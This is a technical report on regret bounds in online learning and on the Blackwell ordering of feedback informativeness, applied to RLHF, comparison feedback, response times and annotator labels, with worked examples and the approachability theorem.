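# Regret guarantees and the informativeness of feedback in learning from human feedback

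## Learners, feedback and regret

Learning from human feedback trains machines on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. For example, no instrument measures how helpful an answer is, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The learner therefore has to improve a quantity it never observes, using only signals about that quantity. A regret guarantee is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how much worse the learner performs, over many rounds, than some benchmark such as the best single course of action. How low that limit can go depends on how informative the signals are.

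The American statistician David Blackwell studied both which signals are worth having and what a learner can guarantee by acting on them. His comparison of experiments, published in 1951 and 1953, gives the condition for one source of signals to serve at least as well as another in every decision. His approachability theorem of 1956 gives the long-run average outcomes that a learner can force against any opponent. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, connects this theorem to the modern theory of learning with low regret.

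### Losses and signals

In online learning, a learner makes decisions one after another and improves as it goes. Training and testing happen together, whereas statistical learning separates them into two phases, as Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains in a 2026 foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019). In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K actions, incurs a loss between 0 and 1 (lower is better) and receives a signal. Much of the literature uses rewards or payoffs instead of losses, which only flips the sign. Much of the subject's difficulty arises because the signal need not reveal the loss.

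In the easiest case, called full information, the learner sees the loss of every action, including the ones it did not take. *Adversarial Online Learning with noise* (2018) gives the example of an investor who puts all his money into one of K stocks each day and, when the market closes, can look up what every other stock would have earned him. Under bandit feedback, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. A website that shows a visitor one advertisement can record whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Similarly, according to *Mean-based algorithms* (2026), pricing software often has no data on what a different price would have brought in.

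In comparison feedback, the learner shows a person two options and sees only which one the person preferred, without a numerical score. The winner may be excellent, or both options may be dreadful and the loser slightly worse, so the learner cannot work out its loss even for the two options it showed. Comparisons are still useful in practice because people find it much easier to compare or rank candidates than to give each one a calibrated score, as Liu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026). Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul survey learning problems based on such comparisons, known as dueling bandits, in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018).

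Many real systems fit none of these cases exactly. Cesa-Bianchi mentions a spam filter that receives user feedback only on messages that reach the inbox. Such a filter can learn whether it blocks too much only by letting some doubtful messages through. The feedback a learner receives depends on its actions, and the more informative action is sometimes the worse one.

### Regret

Suppose a learner has run up a loss of 40 over 100 rounds. Whether that is any good depends on what was available. If always taking action A would have cost 35, and always taking B would have cost 52, the learner did 5 worse than the better of the two, and 5 is its regret. In general, regret is the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of a stated benchmark. The usual benchmark is the best fixed action in hindsight, and then

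R(T) = [ℓ_1(a_1) + ... + ℓ_T(a_T)] − min over a of [ℓ_1(a) + ... + ℓ_T(a)],

where a_t is the action the learner took in round t and ℓ_t(a) is the loss that action a carried in that round. When the learner randomizes, most guarantees concern the expected value of R(T).

Adding the same amount to every action's loss in a round leaves R(T) unchanged. Achieving low regret therefore requires information only about the differences between actions' losses, which will matter for comparisons. A learner can also have low regret and still perform badly. If every action loses 0.9 a round, a learner has zero regret but a total loss of 9,000 after 10,000 rounds. Regret measures performance only relative to a benchmark, and some benchmarks are stricter. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) describes dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best action in each separate round and so is never lower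 than ordinary regret.

A no-regret learner is one whose regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows. The name is slightly misleading, because total regret can keep growing forever as long as it grows more slowly than T.

Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any learner can achieve in a given problem, where a learner's worst case is the environment in which its regret is highest. Proofs usually establish an upper bound by limiting one learner's regret in every environment, and a lower bound by constructing environments in which every learner does badly. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, prove an upper bound of sqrt(2KT) for adversarial bandit feedback. When minimax regret grows in proportion to T, only better signals or stronger assumptions can help, because minimax regret is a property of the problem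 and not of any algorithm.

### Random and adversarial environments

A worst-case regret guarantee is defined over a class of environments. In a random (or stochastic) environment, each round's losses are drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, a model that dates to Thompson (1933). In an adversarial environment, the losses may follow any sequence, including one that an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm could design.

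Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that with full information, follow the leader, the rule of taking whichever action has the best record so far, is optimal in a random environment and fails completely in an adversarial one. The opponent works out which action the rule will take next and assigns a loss of 1 to that action and 0 to all the others. After T rounds the learner has lost T. But there is at least one action that it took in no more than half the rounds, and always taking that action would have lost at most T/2, so regret is at least T/2. The same argument applies to every deterministic rule, because an opponent who knows the rule can always compute its next move. A learner therefore has to randomize to be no-regret in an adversarial environment.

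An adversarial guarantee also holds in random environments, which makes it attractive to a designer who does not know which kind to expect. *A Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2022) notes that designers rarely know this in practice. Under full information, the adversarial guarantee may not even require accepting higher regret in random environments. The same paper cites a proof that Hedge, a standard randomized learner for the adversarial setting, also achieves the optimal regret in random environments.

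Many theorems about adversarial losses, however, assume only an oblivious opponent, who fixes the losses without reacting to the learner's choices. Against an opponent who does react, the best fixed action in hindsight is a doubtful benchmark, because the losses would have been different if the learner had always chosen that action. *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (2014) cites a 2012 result that minimax regret against such opponents grows linearly in T without further constraints. People whose tastes shift with what a system shows them are arguably opponents of this kind.

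Comparisons are much less useful when losses may change freely from round to round. Suppose action A beats action B in each round with probability two-thirds. In one world A wins by 0.1 and loses by 0.9, so B is better on average by about 0.23 a round. In another world A wins by 0.9 and loses by 0.1, so A is better by about 0.57. A learner that sees only which action wins can't tell these worlds apart, so it must split its choices between A and B in the same way in both. Whatever split it uses, its expected regret in one of the worlds is at least about 0.165 a round, however many rounds it plays. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when people rank actions by the current round's losses and make few mistakes, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T on some sequence of losses, even if the person ranks all the actions every time. They also show that no-regret learning is possible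 if the total round-to-round change in the losses grows more slowly than T and the rankings keep some constant amount of noise.

### Reading a rate

Theorems about regret usually give a rate. "Regret of order sqrt(T)" means that regret over T rounds is at most some constant times sqrt(T). Dividing by T gives the average per round. Ignoring constants, over 10,000 rounds the learner loses at most 100 more than the benchmark in total, or 0.01 per round on average. At a rate of T^(2/3), the total is about 464 and the average about 0.046. Halving the average takes 4 times as many rounds at the sqrt(T) rate and 8 times as many at the T^(2/3) rate.

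| Rounds | Average excess loss, order sqrt(T) | Average excess loss, order T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 40,000 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| 80,000 | 0.0035 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

A learner with the slower rate needs a million rounds to reach the average regret that the faster learner reaches after 10,000. If each round uses one paid human judgement, the slower learner's judgements cost a hundred times as much. If total regret is of order T, the average regret per round never shrinks toward zero.

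To plan how much data to collect, it helps to solve the formula for the number of rounds. For full information, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives on the order of (ln K)/ε² rounds to bring average regret down to a target ε.

The factors that multiply the power of T can matter as much as the power itself. Regret is of order sqrt(T ln K) with full information and sqrt(KT) with bandit feedback. The difference is modest for ten actions. At T = 10,000, Hartline's full-information bound on average regret, 2 sqrt(ln K / T), is 0.030, and the bandit bound of Lattimore and Szepesvári is 0.045. For 1,000 actions the bounds are 0.053 and 0.45, and the latter guarantees little when losses lie between 0 and 1. Noise also multiplies regret. In *Adversarial Online Learning with noise*, regret is inversely proportional to a noise parameter that gets smaller as the signals get worse,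 so a parameter of 0.1 means ten times the regret and a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same average.

A language model can write an enormous number of answers to one question. If each answer is a separate action, the number of actions K is so large that any regret bound of order sqrt(KT) is worthless. A useful guarantee therefore has to assume some structure that lets a judgement about one answer carry over to others.

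### RLHF and the Bradley-Terry model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets that structure from a learned scoring function. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they optimize the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the reference policy. The usual objective is the expected reward minus (1/eta) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference policy. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and a small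 eta keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

(Notation is a trap here. Lambert writes β for 1/eta, while *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses β for a quantity that behaves like eta, so a large β means a cautious policy in one text and a bold one in the other.)

Each episode consists of a prompt and one complete answer, so the optimization step looks like a bandit problem in which each answer earns a score. Because the score comes from the reward model rather than a person, a policy can have almost no regret when measured by the scores but a great deal when measured by what people want. The penalty limits how much the reward model's errors affect the policy. When the penalty is weak, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large amount of probability from one answer to the other, so a small error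 in the reward model can become a large one in the policy.

The link between comparisons and scores is most commonly the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer a has a reward r(a), and that a person prefers a to b with probability

s(B(r(a) − r(b))), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function s is the logistic function, and B is the sharpness of choice, equal to 1 unless stated otherwise. With B = 1, a reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of being preferred. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the choices people made most probable.

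The formula depends only on reward differences, so no number of comparisons can show whether the answers are all good or all bad. This doesn't matter for regret, which also depends only on differences. The model assumes a fixed relation between the size of a reward gap and the frequency of wins. This removes the ambiguity of the two worlds above, where A's share of wins was compatible with any size of win. However, the model also assumes that a single stable reward lies behind the choices, which is a strong assumption when the choices come from many different people.

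Sharper choices are not always better for the learner. If the sharpness B is very large, the better answer almost always wins, so a gap of 0.1 produces the same record as a gap of 0.9. If B is near zero, every comparison is close to a coin toss. Liu and colleagues bound the error of rewards estimated from rankings, and the factor in their bound that depends on sharpness is about 44 for B = 0.1, 14 for B = 1 and 49 million for B = 10. This is an upper bound, so the actual effect of sharp choices may be far smaller, but very sharp choices do make rewards harder to estimate, because a judge who never errs gives no information about how much better the winner was. A learner that only has to find the best of a few fixed answers does not need that information and would benefit from such a judge.

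## How to tell whether one kind of feedback is more informative than another

For most pairs of feedback sources, such as a very sharp judge and a hesitant one, which source is more useful depends on what the learner has to find out. Blackwell's theorem identifies the pairs for which one source is at least as good as the other whatever the learner has to decide.

### Blackwell's theorem

A feedback channel is the rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state of the world. Blackwell called this an "experiment", and economists call it an "information structure". In the simplest case, the state is which of two answers is really better, and the signal is an annotator's verdict. With finitely many states and signals, a channel is a table P with one row per state and one column per signal. The entry P(θ, x) is the probability of signal x in state θ, so each row sums to 1.

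A garbling of P is a channel that someone could make from P by adding noise without knowing the state. After receiving x, she draws a new signal y with probability G(x, y) and discards x. The new channel is

Q(θ, y) = Σ_x P(θ, x) G(x, y), or Q = PG as a product of matrices.

The noise G may depend on the signal but never on θ.

A decision problem consists of a prior probability for each state, a finite set of actions and a payoff u(θ, a). A decision rule D gives the probability D(x, a) of taking action a after signal x. Someone who follows D with channel P takes action a in state θ with probability (PD)(θ, a). Blackwell proved that three conditions on a pair of channels P and Q are equivalent:

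1. Q is a garbling of P.
2. Whatever action probabilities a decision rule attains with Q, state by state, some decision rule attains with P.
3. In every decision problem, the best expected payoff with P is at least as high as the best expected payoff with Q.

When these conditions hold, P ranks above Q in the Blackwell order. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem with another equivalent condition. A Bayesian's beliefs after a signal from P have the same average as those after a signal from Q, but are more spread out towards certainty.

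Condition 1 implies condition 2 because someone who has P can simulate Q. Let D be any rule for Q. She can garble each signal from P with G and apply D to the result. Her overall rule is then GD, and P(GD) = (PG)D = QD, so in each state she takes each action with the same probability as someone who applies D to signals from Q. Condition 3 follows because the expected payoff depends on the channel and the rule only through these probabilities.

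The hard direction is from condition 3 back to condition 1. Suppose Q is not a garbling of P. We need a decision problem in which Q does better. Let C be the set of all tables PG, where G turns P's signals into Q's signals. C is convex, because randomizing between two garblings gives another garbling, and it is closed and bounded. Q lies outside it. The separating hyperplane theorem then supplies a weight w(θ, y) for every state and signal such that

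Σ w(θ, y) Q(θ, y) > Σ w(θ, y) M(θ, y) for every M in C.

These weights define a decision problem in which the actions are Q's signals, all n states are equally likely, and action y pays n·w(θ, y) in state θ. Someone who has Q and takes the action matching each signal has an expected payoff equal to the left-hand side. Someone who has P must use some rule G from P's signals to these actions, and her expected payoff is the right-hand side with M = PG. This is lower for every G, so condition 3 fails. Wang (2026) describes the geometry behind this in *Complementary Information Sources*: expected payoff is linear on the set of action probabilities that a channel makes attainable, so comparing the best payoffs across all decision problems amounts to comparing these sets.

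The theorem is useful in practice because condition 1 is easy to check, whereas nobody can go through every decision problem. Finding a G with nonnegative entries, rows that sum to 1 and PG = Q is a linear program. If P is square and invertible, the only candidate is G = P⁻¹Q. Its rows sum to 1 automatically, so one only has to check for negative entries.

### An ordered pair and an unordered pair

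Suppose one annotator is right 80% of the time and another 70% of the time, whichever state is true. Flipping each of the first annotator's verdicts with probability 1/6 makes it right with probability 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7, so the second annotator is a garbling of the first. The first is therefore at least as good for every decision, even if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. The second annotator's verdicts can't be turned into the first's this way, because that would require flipping them with probability −1/4.

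Suppose two reviewers are unreliable in different ways. Reviewer 1 is right 80% of the time in each state. Reviewer 2 says "b" half the time in state B and never in state A.

| | Says "b" in state A | Says "b" in state B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neither reviewer's verdicts are a garbling of the other's. Reviewer 2 says "b" only in state B. Reviewer 1 gives both verdicts in state A, so a garbling of Reviewer 1's verdicts that never produces "b" in state A can never produce it in state B either. Conversely, matching Reviewer 1 in state A means changing 20% of Reviewer 2's "a" verdicts to "b". Producing "b" with probability 0.8 in state B would then require keeping each of Reviewer 2's "b" verdicts with probability 1.4, which is impossible.

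By the theorem, each reviewer must be better for some decision. If the states are equally likely and both errors are equally bad, Reviewer 1 leads to the correct choice 80% of the time and Reviewer 2 75% of the time, because Reviewer 2 misses half of the B cases. Now suppose that choosing b has a payoff of 1 in state B and −10 in state A, while choosing a always has a payoff of 0. After a "b" from Reviewer 1, choosing b has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so it is best to ignore Reviewer 1 and always choose a, for a payoff of 0. Reviewer 2 says "b" a quarter of the time, and only in state B, so following Reviewer 2 has an expected payoff of 0.25. Reviewer 2 is better whenever the loss from wrongly choosing b is more than 1.5.

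No single score can replace the Blackwell order, because a score ranks every pair and the Blackwell order leaves some pairs unranked. Mutual information, the usual measure, is higher for Reviewer 2 at even odds (0.31 bits against 0.28), but Reviewer 1's feedback leads to more correct choices at the same odds.

### From one decision to many rounds

The simulation argument applies to regret almost unchanged. In each round the environment picks a state, the learner takes an action a, and the learner receives a signal through a channel P_a that depends on the action. Suppose a second problem has the same actions, losses and benchmark, but each of its channels is a known garbling Q_a = P_a G_a of the corresponding channel in the first.

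Take any learner designed for the second problem. A designer who faces the first problem can run it too. Each round she takes the action it selects, receives x, draws y from G_a(x, ·) with fresh randomness, and feeds the learner only y. In every state, y has exactly the distribution that Q_a would have given it. The learner's actions and losses therefore have the same joint distribution as in the second problem, and its regret is the same in every environment, including one that reacts to its past actions. Since this works for every learner,

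minimax regret with the channels P_a ≤ minimax regret with the channels Q_a.

Bandit feedback, for example, is a garbling of full information, because one can produce it from full information by deleting the losses of the actions not taken. Its regret bound is indeed higher.

Two premises of this argument need checking. The first is that losses stay the same. If a richer form of feedback takes an annotator five times as long, the inequality still holds for regret per round, but it may not hold for regret per hour of paid work. The second is that the garbling is known. If the learner has to discover how accurate its annotators are, their accuracy is part of the unknown state, and a single G has to work for every accuracy they might have.

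The inequality also concerns the best learner for each problem, and a fixed algorithm can do worse when its feedback improves. For example, an algorithm built for annotators who are right 70% of the time might divide each observed margin over 50% by 0.2 to correct for their noise. If the annotators were right 80% of the time, their margin would be 0.3, and the algorithm would overestimate every effect by half.

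The argument also does not give a rate. Better feedback may reduce minimax regret a great deal or not at all, and finding out which requires analyzing losses and signals together, as this report does later. The argument does not apply to unordered channels.

### Approximate and repeated comparison

Exact garblings are rare, so it helps to know how badly the order fails. The French statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure of this called deficiency. Someone who has P chooses the garbling that imitates Q as closely as possible, and the deficiency of P relative to Q is the error that remains in the worst state:

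δ(P, Q) = min over G of max over θ of ½ Σ_y |Q(θ, y) − (PG)(θ, y)|.

The half-sum is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Deficiency is zero exactly when Q is a garbling of P. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, deficiency is also the largest advantage Q can have over P in any decision problem. Wang extends this result from single sources to sets of sources.

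For the two reviewers, one can calculate both deficiencies by hand. The best way to imitate Reviewer 2 using Reviewer 1's verdicts is to change half of the "b" verdicts to "a". This gives "b" 10% of the time in state A, where Reviewer 2 never says it, and 40% of the time in state B, where Reviewer 2 says it 50% of the time, so the deficiency is 0.10. There should therefore be a decision for which using Reviewer 1 instead of Reviewer 2 lowers the share of correct choices by exactly 10 percentage points. This happens when state B has a prior probability of 0.2 and both kinds of error are equally bad, since Reviewer 2 then leads to 90% correct choices and Reviewer 1 to 80%. The deficiency when imitating Reviewer 1 using Reviewer 2's verdicts is about 0.13, and the difference in correct choices reaches that value when state B has a prior probability of two-thirds.

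The effect of a small deficiency can grow with the number of rounds. If the deficiency is ε per round, the chance that the simulation goes wrong at some point in T rounds can be as high as Tε, and from then on the learner may lose up to 1 in every round. This crude argument bounds the increase in average regret by Tε, so it preserves a no-regret guarantee only if ε shrinks faster than 1/T.

Another way to relax the order is to compare many signals at once. Blackwell asked in 1951 whether n signals from P could rank above n signals from Q when a single signal from each does not. They can. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, worked out when this happens with two states. They define P as dominating Q in large samples if n independent signals from P rank above n from Q for every sufficiently large n. Their criterion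 uses the Rényi divergences

R_t(θ) = (1/(t − 1)) ln Σ_x P(θ, x)^t P(θ′, x)^(1 − t),

where θ′ is the other state. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the limit as t approaches 1. P dominates Q in large samples exactly when its divergence is higher for every t > 0 and for both values of θ, provided that the likelihood ratios are bounded and the two channels' most extreme ratios differ.

An example from Mu and colleagues can be read as comparing a slider with a yes/no verdict. In state 0 the slider is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, and in state 1 its position s has density 1/2 + s. The verdict is "yes" half the time in state 0 and with probability p in state 1. Counting slider positions above the midpoint as "yes" gives "yes" with probability 0.5 in state 0 and 0.625 in state 1. This reproduces the verdict when p = 0.625, so the slider ranks above the verdict at that value.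 At p = 0.63, a single verdict is slightly better than a single slider position for guessing the state at even odds, so the slider no longer ranks above it. But Mu and colleagues find that the slider still has the higher divergences, so a large enough number of slider positions is better for every decision than the same number of verdicts.

Some pairs of reviewers stay unordered however many verdicts each gives. After n "a" verdicts in a row, Reviewer 1 has supplied odds of 4^n to 1 in favour of state A and Reviewer 2 only 2^n to 1, but Reviewer 2 can prove state B and Reviewer 1 never can. The number of verdicts can still change which reviewer is better for a given decision. If the two states are equally likely and both errors are equally bad, Reviewer 1 leads to the right decision more often with one verdict (80% to 75%), but Reviewer 2 does with two (87.5% to 80%) and with three (about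 94% to 90%).

Human feedback usually involves more than two states, and for that case Mu and colleagues conjectured a similar criterion. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026), a preprint, claims a counterexample with three states and two signals that meets the conjectured conditions, but in which the predicted ranking fails at every sample size. The step that rules out a garbling is short enough to check by hand. Every signal of a garbling must have likelihood ratios that are an average of the original channel's ratios. In Liu's example, one signal of the supposed garbling has ratios on the same curve as all of the original channel's, and the curve bends so that no average of other points on it can equal that signal's ratios.

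Both comparisons so far fix the number of signals in advance. A developer who buys labels can instead stop when the labels agree and buy more when they don't, and this flexibility can reverse a ranking. Li and Liu (2026), in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, compare two pools of labels for a question with two possible answers. Crowd labels are right 75% of the time. In the expert pool, 90% of labels are blank and the rest come from an expert who is right 99.9% of the time.

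| Probability of a wrong final decision | Crowd pool | Expert pool |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly twenty labels | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| Twenty labels on average, stopping at will | 0.0017% | 0.0005% |

With exactly twenty labels, there is a 12% chance that none comes from an expert, and the buyer then has to guess. A buyer who can keep buying labels waits until one comes from an expert. Li and Liu prove that, apart from ties, one channel is better for every decision under a large enough sampling budget exactly when its Kullback-Leibler divergence is higher for every ordered pair of states. Here the divergence, in natural logarithms, is about 0.69 per expert-pool label and 0.55 per crowd label. They also show that a buyer can use the expert pool to reproduce exactly anything she could learn from the crowd pool with her own stopping rule. On average, this takes about 0.55/0.69, or 80%, as many labels,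 plus a remainder that grows like the square root of the number of labels. Their setting has one decision at the end, so it fits label buying before deployment better than a problem in which every round adds to regret.

### Response times

A choice together with the time it took ranks at least as high as the choice alone, because anyone can discard the time. How much the time adds depends on how people decide, and the two main studies assume the same account of that, a drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence starts at zero and drifts at a speed equal to the reward gap u between the two options, with random noise on top. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a or −a. It follows that

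P(first option chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−2au)), and average decision time = a·tanh(au)/u.

The choices therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model with sharpness B = 2a. Larger gaps lead to faster decisions. If we code a choice as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals u/a, which gives both the size and the sign of the gap.

In this model, the decision time doesn't indicate which of two answers is better, because it is independent of which one is chosen and its distribution depends only on the size of the gap between them. If the learner already knew that one answer was better by exactly 1 but not which one, the time would add nothing to the choice. Decision times help a learner that needs to estimate the size of the gap, for instance to fit a reward function that carries over to other answers.

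Response times can help a lot in estimating rewards. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) derives the large-sample variance of reward estimates with and without response times. For one pair with a = 1, its formulas imply that a learner without response times needs sinh(2u)/(2u) times as many comparisons to reach the same precision.

| Reward gap u | Better option wins | Comparisons needed without times, as a multiple |
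|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 34 |

When nearly everyone prefers the same answer, another vote for it is hardly news, but the speed of the vote still is.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, tested whether response times help a learner find the best option within a fixed amount of a person's time. They used three existing datasets of human choices and response times. In one, 42 people each made between 60 and 200 choices between pairs of foods. In another, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a reference snack ten times. The researchers fitted a diffusion model to each person's data, used it to generate artificial choices and times, and ran each learning method 300 times per person. On all three datasets, the method picked a wrong option less often when it used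 both choices and response times than when it used choices alone. It performed about equally well without knowing how long people spent taking in the question before they began to weigh it.

Their estimator averages choices and times over repeated presentations of the same pair, but most pairs of answers in RLHF data appear only once. Sawarni and colleagues therefore fit the reward in two stages. They first roughly estimate the reward gap and average time for each pair. They then fit the final reward with a loss function designed so that small errors in those estimates barely affect the result. In one experiment, they used random neural networks as the true reward, simulated 2,000 comparisons, and varied the barrier. Using times this way reduced the mean squared error of the estimated reward from 13.1 to 9.3 at a = 0.5 and from 20.2 to 10.1 at a = 2.5. The reward lost by picking the wrong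 option in new pairs fell by much less, from 0.298 to 0.254 and from 0.376 to 0.309. This is what we would expect if times mostly give information about the sizes of gaps, since picking the better option requires only the sign of the gap.

A serious gap in the evidence is that both studies generated the feedback in their learning experiments from the diffusion model that their estimators assume. Even the experiment by Sawarni and colleagues on text-to-image preferences took its rewards from an existing scoring model and simulated the choices and times. The results show that the estimators work if the model is right, but don't show whether people comparing two long answers behave this way. Their response times include reading time, which depends on the text, and crowdworkers get distracted, a problem that Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The Blackwell order guarantees that a learner can't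 lose by having the times available, since it can ignore them, but not that it can't lose by relying on a wrong model of them.

### Rankings, ratings and the names of annotators

A full ranking of several answers is at least as informative as one comparison read off it, because one can get the comparison by keeping the order of two answers and deleting the rest. A comparison collected directly, however, need not be a garbling of the ranking. A person who has to rank eight answers may grow careless and place two of them less accurately than if she had seen only those two, in which case the direct comparison is a different channel from the one read off the ranking.

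In general, neither ratings nor comparisons are more informative for every task. Suppose that each of two answers is good or bad. A rater judges each answer separately and is right 70% of the time. A judge who sees them side by side picks the good one 90% of the time when they differ, and picks at random when they don't. If exactly one answer is good and the task is to find it, the comparison is right 90% of the time and ratings are right 70% of the time. If both answers are good or both are bad, and the task is to decide whether to publish them, ratings are still right 70% of the time, but the comparison doesn't help. Ratings would be more informative than the comparison only if they were precise enough to reproduce the side-by-side verdict.

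Regret depends only on differences in value between actions, but the second task still matters to a learner that aims for low regret when one action, such as declining to answer, has a known value. The learner then needs to know whether its best answer is better than giving no answer.

A developer can also keep both kinds of feedback available and choose between them once she knows which decision she faces. Wang shows that this menu of two sources is at least as good as a third source for every decision exactly when some fixed lottery over the menu, with its outcome disclosed, ranks above the third source in the Blackwell order.

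Datasets of human judgements often omit who gave each one, and deleting the names is a garbling. Suppose half the annotators are always right and the other half toss a coin. For a single even-odds decision where both errors are equally bad, the learner is right 75% of the time with or without names. In the problem where a wrong b carries a penalty of 10, labels with names are worth 0.25 and anonymous labels are worth nothing. Immorlica and colleagues bound the loss of information for two states and two signals, assuming that no annotator is worse than chance. If the average annotator is a distance ε from being uninformative, a learner without names needs at most on the order of 1/ε times as many labels to be at least as well informed as one with names. Without that assumption the loss has no bound, because anonymous labels from a truthful annotator and one who always lies cancel out.

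### Feedback as a basis for payment

Feedback can also be used to pay someone for an honest report, and its value for that purpose is ranked differently from its value for learning. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, study a principal who cannot check an analyst's report directly but can base the payment on some independent data. They prove that data which rank higher in the Blackwell order allow the principal to elicit at least as much. The converse fails because some noise makes learning harder but leaves the incentive to report honestly intact.

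To see why, suppose an analyst believes that answer B is better with probability p. She then expects the 80% annotator to say "b" with probability 0.2 + 0.6p and the 70% annotator to say it with probability 0.3 + 0.4p. Both formulas rise with p, so the principal can convert the reported p into a forecast of either annotator's verdict and pay 1 minus the squared error of that forecast. With either annotator, the analyst maximizes her expected payment by reporting p honestly. The expected penalty for a given lie is 2.25 times as large with the 80% annotator as with the 70% annotator, but the principal can make the penalties equal by multiplying the payments for the 70% annotator by 2.25.

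## How to build a learner with a regret guarantee

A learner with K actions has K regrets, one against each action, and a regret guarantee has to cover all of them at once. For a single payoff, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the most a player can guarantee against any opponent. Several payoffs are harder to control because improving one may worsen another. Blackwell's approachability theorem establishes which combinations of long-run average payoffs a player can guarantee, and its proof includes a strategy for doing so, which for regret reduces to a rule simple enough to run by hand.

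### Games with vector payoffs

In each round t, the learner chooses a move x_t from a set X, the opponent chooses a move y_t from a set Y, and the result is a payoff vector u(x_t, y_t) with d components. A move is usually a list of probabilities over finitely many actions, and u then gives expected payoffs. The theory assumes that X and Y are convex, closed and bounded, and that u is linear in each player's move when the other move is fixed.

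With a single payoff, a player can ask how much it is sure to get. Vectors have no natural order from worse to better, so Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, asked instead whether the player can steer its payoff into a target set S. The components might be regrets, or an answer's scores on several criteria. The target is approachable if the learner has a strategy for which the distance between S and the average payoff

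A_T = [u(x_1, y_1) + ... + u(x_T, y_T)]/T

goes to zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

The definition refers to the average payoff because a learner usually can't guarantee that the payoff in a single round will be in the target set. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give a simple example. The learner chooses x and the opponent chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The payoff is the pair (x, y), and the target is the diagonal, where x = y. A learner who knew y could choose x = y, but one who has to move without knowing y can't be sure of hitting the diagonal, because no x equals every y.

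When the game is repeated, the learner can solve the problem by copying the opponent's previous move, so that x_t = y_(t−1). The two players' moves then have the same total, except for the learner's first move and the opponent's last, so their averages differ by at most 1/T. The average payoff therefore converges to the diagonal, even though the learner may miss it in every round.

### The theorem and its two conditions

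For a closed convex target S, the following three statements are equivalent:

1. S is approachable.
2. For every half-space H that contains S, the learner has a move x such that u(x, y) lies in H for every y.
3. For every move y, the learner has a reply x such that u(x, y) lies in S.

A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, such as all points on or below a line in the plane. In condition 2 the learner must commit to a move before the opponent does, but it only has to land on the correct side of one hyperplane. In condition 3 it must land in the target itself, but it knows the opponent's move. Blackwell's own theorem uses condition 2, and condition 3 is essentially a corollary of it. Abernethy and colleagues call a target "halfspace-satisfiable" if it meets condition 2 and "response-satisfiable" if it meets condition 3. Paxton uses "response-satisfiable" for condition 2, so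 readers of both texts should go by the definitions.

The diagonal meets both conditions. Condition 3 holds because the learner can reply to y with x = y. Condition 2 holds because x = 0 guarantees x ≤ y and x = 1 guarantees x ≥ y, so the learner can guarantee either side of the diagonal, although no single move guarantees both.

Condition 3 implies condition 2. The half-space is the set of all z with θ·z ≤ c, where θ·z is the sum of the products of the components. Then θ·u(x, y) is the payoff of an ordinary game with a single number as its payoff, which the learner tries to keep at or below c. By condition 3, the learner can do so if it knows y. By the minimax theorem, knowing the opponent's move is no advantage in such a game, so some x keeps θ·u(x, y) at or below c for every y.

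Conversely, suppose condition 3 fails, so the opponent has a move y₀ against which no reply gives a payoff in S. The payoffs the learner can get against y₀ form a closed, bounded, convex set that doesn't meet S, so some hyperplane separates the two. The learner can't guarantee a payoff on the side that contains S, because the opponent can play y₀. S isn't approachable either, because if the opponent plays y₀ in every round, the average payoff stays at least a fixed distance from S.

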